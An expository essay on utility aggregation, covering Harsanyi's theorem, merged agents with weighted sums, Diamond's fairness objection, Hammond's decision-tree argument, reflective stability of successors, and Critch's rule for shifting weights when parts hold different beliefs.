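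The theorem holds without the assumption, although the weights may then not be unique. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) derives it from a separating hyperplane. Hänni uses linear algebra and treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If U is not a constant plus a weighted sum of the parts' lists, subtracting the closest such sum from U leaves a remainder at right angles to every part's list. In a lottery that gives all outcomes the same probability, shifting the probabilities slightly in proportion to the remainder changes the expected utility of the whole but not of any part. The whole therefore prefers one lottery to another when every part is indifferent, which contradicts unanimity.

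Unanimity therefore rules out the whole caring about anything that none of its parts cares about. Hänni doubts that this is right for every whole and thinks the human mind is probably an exception. For example, the nurse may care about being someone who keeps her word, even though neither her ambition nor her love for her father gives her that concern. We could count this concern as a third part, but then we would be choosing the parts to make the theorem fit.

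### What the theorem assumes about the whole

Harsanyi's theorem is conditional: if a group of expected utility maximisers itself maximises expected utility and respects unanimity, its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the group maximises expected utility. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explicitly lists among the conditions that social preferences conform to expected utility theory. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a household that violates independence, and can't be used to show that the household is making a mistake.

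One argument for the missing premise comes from Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*. He starts from decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. He requires that conduct depend only on consequences, and that an agent who reaches a later point in a tree behave as it would if the tree began there. From these requirements he derives a preference ordering that satisfies independence, and a continuity condition then yields expected utility. Hammond's argument is about carrying out plans over time, and someone can accept unanimity without accepting it.

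The hyperplane argument from the first section doesn't need the premise that the whole ranks all lotteries by expected utility. It assumes only that the whole chose an efficient policy, but its weights are specific to that policy and don't determine how the whole would rank the policies it rejected. Harsanyi's weights cover every pair of lotteries, but only because he adopted this premise.

### The merger argument

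The hyperplane argument supports a more direct case for maximisation. Suppose Alice and Bob, each an expected utility maximiser, are about to replace themselves with a single agent that will act for both, and must choose its policy. Each policy has an expected utility for Alice and another for Bob, so it corresponds to a point in a plane. A policy is inefficient if some alternative is better for one of them and no worse for the other, in which case they would do better to choose the alternative. They may bargain hard over which efficient policy to choose, but neither has a reason to insist on an inefficient one.

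Whatever efficient point Alice and Bob choose, there are weights for which it maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. At a corner of the frontier (the edge made up of efficient points), or where the frontier curves, the weights can be chosen so that no other point has as high a sum. In these cases, Alice and Bob can build an agent that maximises the sum, and it will follow the policy they agreed on.

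If their point is in the middle of a straight stretch, every point on the stretch has the same sum, so maximising the sum is not enough to select the one they chose. They can still reach it by tossing a coin, biased if necessary, between the policies at the two ends, which both maximise the sum too. So an efficient merger of two agents produces either an expected utility maximiser or a coin toss that decides which maximiser to build.

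This is a better reply to a sceptic than Harsanyi's theorem, because it derives the merged agent's behaviour from something both parties want. It still assumes that Alice and Bob are maximisers before they merge, that they agree about probabilities, that they can compare complete policies in advance, and that each can trust the new agent to do what they agreed. That trust could fail, for example, because the loser of a coin toss has a motive to back out.

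### Alice, Bob and a cake

Now let Alice and Bob divide a cake, and suppose that each one's utility equals the share he or she gets. If Alice's share is x and the weights are v and w, the weighted sum is

vx + w(1 − x) = w + (v − w)x.

When v is larger than w, the sum is highest at x = 1, so Alice gets the whole cake. When w is larger, Bob gets it. When the weights are equal, every division has the same sum, so the merged agent is indifferent between them. A small difference can break this indifference. If cutting the cake loses a crumb, the agent won't cut it, and if Bob's plate is a step further away, Alice gets everything.

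The result is different if each extra bit of cake adds less to a person's enjoyment. Suppose utility is the square root of the share, so half a cake is worth about 0.71 rather than 0.5. The frontier is then a quarter circle, with a different slope at every point. The sum v√x + w√(1 − x) is highest at x = v²/(v² + w²).

| Alice's weight : Bob's weight | Alice's share, utility equal to share | Alice's share, utility equal to square root |
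|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | all | 80% |
| 1.1 : 1 | all | 55% |
| 1 : 1 | any | 50% |
| 1 : 1.1 | none | 45% |
| 1 : 2 | none | 20% |

With diminishing returns, each pair of weights determines one division of the cake, and a small change in the weights changes that division only slightly. Tossing a coin for the whole cake is now worse for both than an even split, because the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and the even split gives each 0.71.

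Linear utility is stranger than it sounds. Someone whose utility is linear in cake is as happy with an even chance of a whole cake as with half a cake for certain, and would take the gamble if the prize were one crumb larger. Critics of expected utility rely on this linear case when they argue that a weighted sum leaves no room for a fair settlement between the parts.

Suppose that each day's cake is equally likely to arrive at Alice's office or at Bob's, and that a tenth of whatever they send across town spoils. If they always cut the cake in half, whoever is nearer gets 0.5 and the other gets 0.45, so each averages 0.475. If whoever is nearer always gets the whole cake, each averages 0.5. Alice and Bob would both choose this second arrangement in advance, even though it looks unfair on any one day, and an agent that gave their utilities equal weight would choose it too.

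This defence depends on luck evening out. If the cake always arrives at Alice's office, Bob never gets any under equal weights. The agent is indifferent again only if Bob's weight is 10/9 of Alice's, and then the slightest error in estimating how much of the cake spoils would send every cake to the same person.

### One kidney and two patients

With equal weights and no spoilage, Alice and Bob might want their agent to toss a coin for the cake. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the cake to Alice, so it can toss the coin but can't prefer to. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to question Harsanyi's premise that the whole satisfies independence.

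Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Many people think it would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney, but better to toss a coin than to pick one. Independence rules out this combination of views. If the two options are equally good, they must remain equally good when we mix each with an even chance of giving the kidney to the first patient. The first option is then still giving it to the first patient for certain, while the second becomes the coin toss, so the toss can be no better than simply giving the first patient the kidney.

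The preference for tossing doesn't conflict with unanimity, since the favoured patient prefers the certain award and the other prefers the toss. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and finds that even very weak notions of fairness in people's chances contradict independence. It also finds that five leading theories of people's concern for fairness leave out fair chances when they are extended to lotteries using expected utility. Those theories deal with inequality in the final allocation, and a single kidney is allocated just as unequally with a toss as without one.

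Harsanyi replied that a lottery does not make the allocation any more equal, because only one patient ends up with a kidney. He also didn't think the coin relieves the doctor of a painful decision, because the doctor is still free to ignore the result. But Diamond's point was about the chances people had beforehand, and Harsanyi's reply assumes that these don't matter in themselves. The patient who lost the toss had an even chance of getting the kidney, unlike a patient whom the doctor simply passed over.

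Hammond's requirement about decision trees raises a harder problem for Diamond. Suppose the coin has come up for the first patient. The doctor can now hand over the kidney or toss again, and this looks like the choice he began with. If he preferred a toss then, he should prefer one now, and so he never gives the kidney to anyone. To stop tossing, he has to treat the first toss as still relevant after it is over.

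The philosopher John Broome's answer to Diamond lets the doctor do that without giving up independence. Broome includes fairness in the description of the outcome. Dying after losing a fair toss and dying after being passed over are then different outcomes, and the second is worse because the patient was also treated unfairly. Suppose that receiving the kidney adds 1 to a patient's utility and that unfair treatment subtracts 0.2 from the other patient's. With equal weights, total utility is 0.8 if the doctor picks a patient and 1 if he tosses a coin. He should therefore toss once and then hand over the kidney, which breaks no axiom. Hammond similarly argues that critics of expected utility underestimate how much a "consequence" can include.

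As the first section explained, the danger in this move is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are described finely enough. Broome therefore needs to limit which differences may count, though fairness is a good candidate for inclusion because people plainly care about it. The axioms are also awkward here, because they require preferences over every lottery on the new outcomes. One such lottery would give a patient, with certainty, the outcome "gets the kidney by winning a fair toss", but a toss she is certain to win isn't fair.

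The reply also works only if the unfairness is bad for one of the parts. This is plausible for patients, but it is false for Alice and Bob as described, because each cares only about cake. If their household cared about fairness between them, it would have a preference that neither of them has, which Harsanyi's unanimity premise rules out. Anyone who thinks the household should still care about fairness has to reject either unanimity or independence.

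### What the sum measures and where the weights come from

Harsanyi offered the theorem in support of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recall that the economist Amartya Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. John Weymark developed Sen's criticism, which is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent people's attitudes to gambles and may not be proportional to their well-being.

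Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, total utility is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory, so he did not overlook a separate quantity. Utilitarians need to settle whether the sum measures well-being. For the question of whether an agent must maximise a fixed function, it is enough that some weighted sum fits the agent's choices.

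Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the hyperplane argument determines what the weights should be. In the proof about the household, Alice's weight came from the household's preferences, and the premises allowed any positive number. In the merger argument, the weights come from whichever point Alice and Bob agree on. The weights also depend on the scales of the utilities, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves arbitrary. Broome can therefore build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum.

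Harsanyi argued for equal weights on separate grounds. He held that moral preferences are those of a sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and such an observer would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from the principle that it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being. Both arguments have force when the parts being combined are citizens, but much less when they are a nurse's ambition and her love for her father. It isn't clear what it would mean for the two to be equally satisfied, or why they should count equally if they were.

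Another proposal is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then add them. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) mentions a recent theorem that leads to this rule. Under this rule, the weights depend on the best and worst outcomes on the list. Suppose we add a case of food poisoning that only Alice could suffer, and that is a hundred times as far below no cake, for her, as a whole cake is above it. The difference between a cake and no cake on her rescaled utility then shrinks from 1 to 1/101, so Bob gets the cake, even if nobody is ever at risk of being poisoned.

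The weights can also be a by-product of a bargain. Suppose Alice and Bob, whose utilities are linear in cake, agree always to end up with equal amounts. If nothing spoils, each gets half a cake, which maximises a weighted sum of their utilities only if the weights are equal. If the cake arrives at Alice's office and a tenth of Bob's portion spoils on the way to him, each ends up with 9/19 of a cake, which maximises a weighted sum only if Bob's weight is 10/9 of Alice's. Both divisions are efficient, but no single pair of weights fits both.

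## Why the weights should stay the same from one decision to the next

Alice and Bob's rule of always ending up with equal amounts of cake wastes nothing on any one day, but it can be wasteful over two. Suppose one cake arrives at Alice's office each day. Nothing spoils on Monday, but on Tuesday a tenth of whatever she sends to Bob spoils. The rule gives each of them half a cake on Monday and 9/19 of a cake on Tuesday, or about 0.97 of a cake in all. If Bob took all of Monday's cake and Alice took all of Tuesday's, each would have a whole cake.

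The loss can be much larger. Suppose an agent with two parts, A and B, faces two decisions. In the first, it can give 4 units of utility to A or 1 to B. In the second, it can give 1 to A or 4 to B. The agent has four policies.

| First decision | Second decision | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A | Favour A | 5 | 0 |
| Favour A | Favour B | 4 | 4 |
| Favour B | Favour A | 1 | 1 |
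| Favour B | Favour B | 0 | 5 |

An agent that favours B first and A second ends with (1, 1). Each choice is efficient on its own, since each decision has one option better for A and one better for B. The policy is still inefficient, because favouring A first and B second gives each part 4.

A weighted sum favours B in the first decision only if B's weight is at least four times A's, and favours A in the second only if A's weight is at least four times B's, so no single pair of weights does both. Any constant ratio between 1:4 and 4:1, including equal weights, leads to (4, 4). More lopsided weights lead to (5, 0) or (0, 5), which are bad for one part, but neither part could do better without the other doing worse.

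Changing the weights can be harmless if there are few options. If the ratio moved from 1:1 to 2:1 between the decisions, the result would still be (4, 4). When the options vary smoothly, even a small change leaves both people with less utility than they could have had. Suppose Alice and Bob share one cake a day for two days, and each person's utility from a cake is the square root of their share. Weights of 2:1 on the first day and 1:2 on the second give each of them a total of 1.34, whereas equal weights on both days give each 1.41.

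*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who makes many choices between saving children and saving old people. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two old people. If he makes the second exchange twice, he has saved no extra children and four fewer old people overall. He can avoid such losses only if all his choices fit a single rate of exchange between children and old people.

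### One set of weights for a whole policy

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the general result for two parties who build a machine to act for them over many steps. The proof applies the hyperplane argument from the first section to complete policies. The separating line gives one pair of weights for an entire efficient policy.

The proof doesn't require utility to add up over time. When utility does add up, as in the table, and one decision doesn't affect the options in another, maximising the total weighted sum requires maximising the weighted sum in each decision. The weights are the same in every decision because they came from a single line.

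The same reasoning applies when the standards are possible worlds and the weights are a prior. Suppose a coin has landed but nobody has looked at it, and a gambler must choose between a bet that pays 4 on heads and one that pays 1 on tails. She then chooses between a bet that pays 1 on heads and one that pays 4 on tails. If she backs tails first and heads second, she wins 1 however the coin landed, while the opposite choices would have won her 4. Her first choice fits a probability of heads of at most 1/5, and her second a probability of at least 4/5. Evidence seen between the bets could have justified this shift without any change of prior.

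### What the argument takes for granted

The agent must consider the second decision when it makes the first, but it need not think the second is likely to arise. Suppose the chance that it will arise is one in ten. If the agent favours B in the first decision and A in the second, A gets an average of 0.1 and B an average of 1. If it instead favours A in the first decision with probability 1/5, and always favours B in the second, both averages are higher, at 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. This argument does not cover decisions that nobody thought of, which a later section discusses.

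The policy must also be binding. Suppose B controls the first decision and A controls the second. If B gives A 4 units in the first, A does better to decide the second in its own favour too and finish with 5. B expects this, so it takes 1 unit for itself in the first decision, and they end with (1, 1). Although neither has miscalculated, they waste utility because nothing holds A to a promise.

The parts must also agree about probabilities. If they don't, an efficient policy can shift its weights as evidence comes in. The next section explains why.

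Finally, constant weights keep the overall utility function fixed only if the parts' own utility functions don't change. Suppose the nurse gives equal weight to her ambition and her love for her father, and that after two years her ambition changes from running a ward to doing research. The weights are still equal, but they now combine different functions, so the sum is different too. The argument for constant weights doesn't rule this out, because it takes the parts' utility functions as given. We could treat her ambition as a compromise between smaller drives and apply the argument again, but then we would have to explain why those drives stay the same.

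### Hammond's decision trees

Peter Hammond's 1988 argument starts from an agent's behaviour in decision trees, rather than from parts with utilities. The requirements that the last section used against Diamond come from this argument. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents an AI-written summary of Hammond's paper of the same name. Hammond called the summary very good. His main theorem has three premises.

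The first is that only consequences matter. If two decision trees make the same consequences attainable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), a later version of the argument, includes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. He then realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Both ways of buying the radio leave him with the same car, radio and bank balance, so he should make the same decision in both cases.

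The second premise is that an agent that reaches a later point in a tree acts as it would if the tree began there. The third is that the agent has some acceptable option in every finite tree that we can build from the consequences.

Independence follows from comparing two trees. In one, a coin is tossed first. If it lands tails, our traveller spends the week at home, and if it lands heads, she chooses between Cardiff and Bangkok. In the other, she must choose her city before the toss. Both trees offer the same two lotteries. If she prefers Cardiff, then by the second premise she chooses it after heads in the first tree. By the first premise, she must then choose the lottery with Cardiff in the second tree, as independence requires.

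A similar argument rules out circular preferences. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff. When all three are available, she must find at least one acceptable, say Bangkok. Now suppose she first chooses between taking Amsterdam and going on to a second choice, between Bangkok and Cardiff. If she goes on, she takes Cardiff because she prefers it to Bangkok. She therefore never ends up in Bangkok, although the same three cities were available.

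Completeness is easier to establish, because the rule always selects at least one acceptable option. If it selects two, the theorem treats them as equally good. Grilo concedes that an agent who found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave in the same way. That is true of a single pair, but suppose she would accept either Cardiff or Bangkok, and would still accept either if Bangkok came with ten pounds. If the theorem treats both pairs as ties, Bangkok must be as good without the ten pounds as with them, yet she obviously prefers it with them. So the theorem excludes some behaviour that people would naturally explain by incomparability.

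The theorem assumes that preferences last rather than proving that they must. Hammond's rule assigns the same acceptable moves to a decision tree whether the agent faces it on Monday or Tuesday, so a nurse whose values change overnight violates a premise. Hammond sets aside "transformative" experiences, as well as consequences missing from the agent's tree because nobody could foresee them.

### A theorem about choosing a successor

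*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) presents a theorem meant to assume less than the complete class theorem, which it criticises for starting with a utility function. The paper asks why an agent must have preferences at all, and its theorem starts with an agent that might respond to its options in any way.

Its first axiom is "consequentialism", in an unusually weak sense of the word. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each available action. An agent is consequentialist if this list determines its probability of taking each action. An agent that always takes the first action is therefore consequentialist, and so is one that picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

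The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns a leader who must choose a successor before retiring. The successor will face one of several scenarios, with known probabilities that don't depend on who gets the job. Each candidate therefore amounts to a lottery over final outcomes, so the leader chooses from a list of lotteries, as in any other scenario. A valid successor is one who would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a valid successor is available, the leader's choice has the same overall result as appointing one.

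The agent that aims for 12 fails this test because it would appoint a successor who chooses differently than it does. Offered 6 or 20, the agent takes 6, which is closer to 12. Suppose its successor will face that choice in either of two equally likely scenarios. A successor who chose as the agent does would take 6 in both, for an average of 6. A candidate who would take 6 in one and 20 in the other has an average of 13, which is closer to 12, so the agent prefers that candidate.

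The first lemma is that a stable agent never declines a shift of probability in one scenario and the opposite shift in another. An agent that always takes the first action declines both. Offered Bangkok and then Cardiff, it declines to move from Bangkok to Cardiff. Offered them in the reverse order, it declines to move from Cardiff to Bangkok. The table gives two situations in which such an agent has to choose between two candidates.

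| Equally likely lists for the successor | First candidate | Second candidate | Valid successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, Cardiff; or Cardiff, Bangkok | Takes the first item: a coin toss between the cities | Always takes Bangkok: Bangkok for certain | First |
| Bangkok, Cardiff; or Bangkok, Bangkok | Takes Cardiff if possible: a coin toss between the cities | Takes the first item: Bangkok for certain | Second |

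In both rows, the leader sees the same list, with a coin toss first and Bangkok for certain second. The first axiom requires it to respond the same way in both, but stability requires the first candidate in one row and the second in the other. The general proof uses this construction with arbitrary lotteries in place of the cities.

A stable agent therefore never randomises between different lotteries, because from a point partway between two lotteries it could have shifted towards either. So the doctor who tosses a coin to decide who gets the kidney is unstable, if the outcomes record only who receives it.

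The second lemma collects the shifts that the agent declined across all scenarios into one set and shows that this set is convex. If the agent declined one shift in one scenario and another in a second, we can offer it a mixture of the two as a choice of successor, and it must decline that too. The opposite shifts also form a convex set, and by the first lemma the two sets don't overlap. The third lemma separates them with a hyperplane. The vector perpendicular to this hyperplane gives a number to each outcome, and the agent always picks a lottery with the highest expected value of those numbers. The same numbers apply in every scenario because the first set includes the declined shifts from all of them.

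If a declined shift lies in the hyperplane itself, the two lotteries it connects tie. The fourth lemma then repeats the separation inside the hyperplane to find a second utility function that breaks the ties, then a third, and so on. With n outcomes there are n − 1 functions. They rank lotteries lexicographically, so each function matters only when all the earlier ones tie.

Hammond gives an example of such a ranking with three outcomes, in which the agent first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the chance of the best only if there is a tie. This ranking satisfies all of Hammond's premises except continuity, and no single utility function represents it. So the agents in the 2026 theorem always maximise their first function, but that function may leave out some of what they prefer. A fifth lemma proves the converse, that every such lexicographic agent is reflectively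 stable. A valid successor does best in each scenario, so no other candidate can do better on average.

The theorem assumes stability and derives the utility functions from it, so it doesn't show that an unstable agent is making a mistake. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. It would approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it might also approve of a maximiser, since that would be good enough too. The successor would then choose differently, but by the satisficer's own standard that isn't a mistake.

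### Agents that consider more than their options

The theorem depends heavily on its first axiom. The leader in the table failed because its choice could depend only on the candidates' lotteries. If it could also consider how the candidates behave, it could appoint the valid successor in both rows, and the habit of taking the first item could pass from leader to leader indefinitely. A monastery preserves its rule in this way when it accepts as abbot only someone who will keep that rule, whether or not the rule maximises anything.

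The axiom also excludes agents whose choices depend on the past. Suppose A and B take turns, so that whoever lost the last decision wins the next. The agent's second choice then depends on who won the first, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, but the earlier argument about whole policies still applies. Taking turns gives (4, 4) if A wins the first decision but (1, 1) if B does, and in that case both parts would have done better under constant equal weights.

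One reply is to include the past in the outcomes, much like Broome's reply on fairness. It has the same problem with impossible lotteries, because the second axiom covers every possible succession, including one in which B "wins after losing" even though B has never lost. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises this problem for arguments from decision trees too.

The post suggests a way round this. It starts with an agent that cares only about money, for whom all the trees make sense, and rejects any decision rule that would lead that agent to an avoidable loss. If one rule should serve all agents, whatever they care about, maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest remaining rule. This argument from simplicity is not a proof, and someone who cares about fairness or keeping promises could deny that the rule for money extends to them.

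### Keeping one's values and changing them

Omohundro argued that an agent that could change its utility function should avoid doing so, because a future self with other goals would serve its present goals badly. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates this with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want people to be murdered, and he expects that he will murder some if he takes the pill, so he refuses.

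Arbital notes that an agent that wants to keep its values may fail to do so because it may not understand which changes to itself would preserve its preferences. The words "by default" in the title also matter, because a maximiser will give up its utility function if the exchange is good enough by that function. Alice and Bob did this when they replaced themselves with a merged agent whose utility function differed from both of theirs.

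The argument also relies on judging every change by the values that came before it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew questions this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Choices such as becoming a parent can change what a person values, and it isn't obvious that she should make them by her present values alone. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as something like a group, and proposes that she choose by a weighted average of their utilities.

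Suppose the nurse now gives staying a utility of 7 and the new post 6. She expects the post to change her, so that in ten years she would give it 10. Her values will not change if she stays. Her present values favour staying. But if her present and future selves count equally, and we can compare their scales, the post averages 8 and staying averages 7. She could then rationally take the post, knowing that it will change her.

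Equal weights would be disastrous for Gandhi, though, because the average would favour taking the pill if it made him enjoy murder enough. He has to give that future self little or no weight, and averaging alone doesn't explain why the murderer should count for less than a nurse who has come to love her new work. A defender of fixed values can say that the difference comes from Gandhi's present values. Pettigrew's approach can allow for this, since the weights may depend on which changes a person has reason to endorse, but the average doesn't provide that reason.

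The case for constant weights also applies to one person at different ages. At thirty, the nurse can do something worth 1 to herself or 4 to her older self. At fifty, she can do something worth 1 to herself or 4 by the values she had at thirty, such as keeping open a charity she founded. If she favours her current self each time, each self gets 1, but if she weights both selves equally throughout, each gets 4. With equal weights, her choices at both ages maximise the same weighted sum, even though her values have changed.

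## Parts that hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem and the case for constant weights both assume that the parts agree about probabilities, but people often disagree about facts as well as values. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to achieve them. Their model uses Leonard Savage's framework and gives each person a prior as well as a utility function. An option leads to an outcome in each state of the world, and each person calculates its expected utility using their own prior.

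### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa and his co-authors imagine two men who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and he prefers fighting to backing out. They can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 1.

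Suppose a whole made up of the two men has to decide whether the duel should go ahead. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to gambles whose probabilities both men accept, such as coin tosses, so the whole's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights v and w. The whole also needs its own probability q that the first man will win. Its expected utility from the duel is then

v(6q − 5) + w(1 − 6q).

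If q is from 1/6 to 5/6, this is negative for any positive weights, and the whole rejects a duel that both men want. If the whole shares the first man's 85 per cent, it prefers the duel only if his weight is more than 41 times the other's. To respect the men's agreement, the whole has to lean strongly towards one man's belief about who will win and also give his interests far more weight.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The men disagree about who will win and about who should win, and these disagreements cancel out. Mongin argues that a shared preference shouldn't bind society if people hold it for conflicting reasons.

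### Two impossibility results

The duel is an instance of a general conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that give a group its own prior and utility function, which it then uses to maximise expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
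2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all the members share a belief, so does the group.
4. The group's decisions are always Pareto-efficient.

The first two conditions keep wishful thinking out of the group's view of the facts. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that a procedure for beliefs meets all four conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it copies the group's prior from a single member.

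Their result concerns procedures that must work for any combination of members. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a single group with given priors and utility functions and asked whether any preferences for the whole could satisfy Savage's axioms and respect unanimity. He assumed that the members' priors, or their utility functions, are affinely independent, meaning that none equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the others. Two people's priors meet this condition whenever they differ.

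Mongin showed that if the whole only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, the result is some form of dictatorship. If the whole must also share any member's preference that no other member opposes, as in Harsanyi's third premise, then even dictatorship fails, because a dictator's indifference would override everyone else's preferences. A solution then requires identical utilities if the members' priors are independent, and identical priors if their utilities are independent. Other solutions may exist when independence fails, for example if one member's prior is the average of two others'.

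An agent whose parts disagree about both facts and values generally has to give up either unanimity or Savage's version of expected utility. Andrew Critch kept Pareto efficiency and worked out how such an agent would behave.

### How the weights follow the evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob must choose a policy for dividing a cake tomorrow, and the policy may depend on the weather. Neither cares about the weather, but Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4. Each judges a policy by his or her own probabilities, but the hyperplane argument still applies, so an efficient policy maximises

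w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an average taken with Alice's probabilities and E₂ an average taken with Bob's.

To see what the policy does after a particular observation o, we split each average according to what the agent might observe. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over all observations, of P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o], and Bob's splits in the same way. The total is then

Σₒ ( w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o] ).

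The agent's choice after rain affects only the term for rain, so it can maximise each term separately. After observing o, it therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each person's original weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to o, so Alice's weight is w₁P₁(o) and Bob's is w₂P₂(o).

The same reasoning covers a long series of observations. The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so each new observation multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave it. These probabilities take the agent's own actions as given, so nobody gains weight by predicting what the agent will do. If Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities, the ratio of their weights never changes.

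Suppose the weights start equal and each person's utility is the square root of their share, as in the earlier cake example.

| Weather | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight | Rescaled to add up to 1 | Alice's share of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 80% |
| Dry | ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 | ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 10% |

Alice expects a utility of 0.78 from this policy by her own probabilities, and Bob expects 0.75 by his. An even split would give each of them 0.71. The policy works like a bet on the weather with cake as the stake. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not otherwise matter to either person's plans, but it determines who gets the money.

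Critch also gives an example of a policy that no agent with constant weights would follow. Alice is 90 per cent sure that a robot will see a cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green. Each gives a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. If Alice gets the cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from halving it. An agent with constant weights gives Alice the whole cake only if she has at least two thirds of the total weight, and gives it to Bob only if she has at most one third, so it can't do both, even if it breaks ties by colour.

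Besides shifting the weights, an efficient agent must keep the two sets of beliefs separate. When deciding whether to buy tickets for an outdoor concert, it uses Alice's forecast to estimate their value to Alice and Bob's forecast to estimate their value to Bob.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule on a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that every move would succeed, while the other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would slip. When the ice was safe, the agent set off towards the second goal. Each successful move multiplied the second party's weight relative to the first's by 0.8. After eight such moves, the relative weight had fallen to about 17 per cent of its starting level, and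 the agent turned towards the first goal. On slippery ice, the first move slipped. The first party had given a slip zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for the second goal.

### What stays fixed

Alice and Bob's agent follows a policy that maximises one fixed sum with equal weights, whatever the weather. But someone who watched the agent only after rain would think that it valued Alice's utility twice as much as Bob's. After a dry day, it would seem to value Bob's three times as much as Alice's, as if the weather had changed its utility function.

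Critch shows how to turn the sum into an ordinary expected utility, even though its two averages use different priors. The construction adds a hidden coin that lands on "Alice" or "Bob" with probabilities equal to the starting weights. The weather follows Alice's probabilities if the coin lands on "Alice" and Bob's if it lands on "Bob". The agent then has one prior over the coin and the weather together, and one utility function, which equals Alice's U₁ in the first case and Bob's U₂ in the second. This prior gives rain a probability of 0.6. After rain, ordinary updating raises the probability of "Alice" from 1/2 to 2/3, so the apparent change of values can be described as a change of belief.

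Critch admits that the coin is fictional. It links two unrelated questions, because being right about rain gives Alice no better claim to cake. But he suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like this, the shift in weights might feel to that person like finding the answer to a moral question.

Without the coin, the agent acts as if a slice for Alice were worth more when it rains, although neither Alice nor Bob thinks so. Savage's axioms require an outcome to have the same utility in every state. The efficient policy breaks that requirement, so Critch's theorem doesn't contradict Mongin's. Whether the agent has a fixed utility function again depends on what we count as a state or an outcome.

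Given the parts' beliefs, the rule still allows the weights to change only in response to evidence, and only by the amounts that the parts' predictions determine. A nurse who gives more weight to her love for her father whenever she is tired breaks the rule, unless the part of her that loves him and the part that is ambitious somehow made different predictions about her tiredness.

### Betting away one's influence

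In *Complete Class*, Demski compares Critch's rule with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Someone who bets badly under futarchy loses money but keeps an equal say over the government's goals. Critch's rule has the parts bet their votes, so a part that bets badly loses influence, which Demski concedes is perhaps rather harsh.

If Alice and Bob keep making the same forecasts, each dry day divides Alice's weight relative to Bob's by three. After ten dry days in a row, Bob's weight is about 59,000 times hers, and she gets almost no cake.

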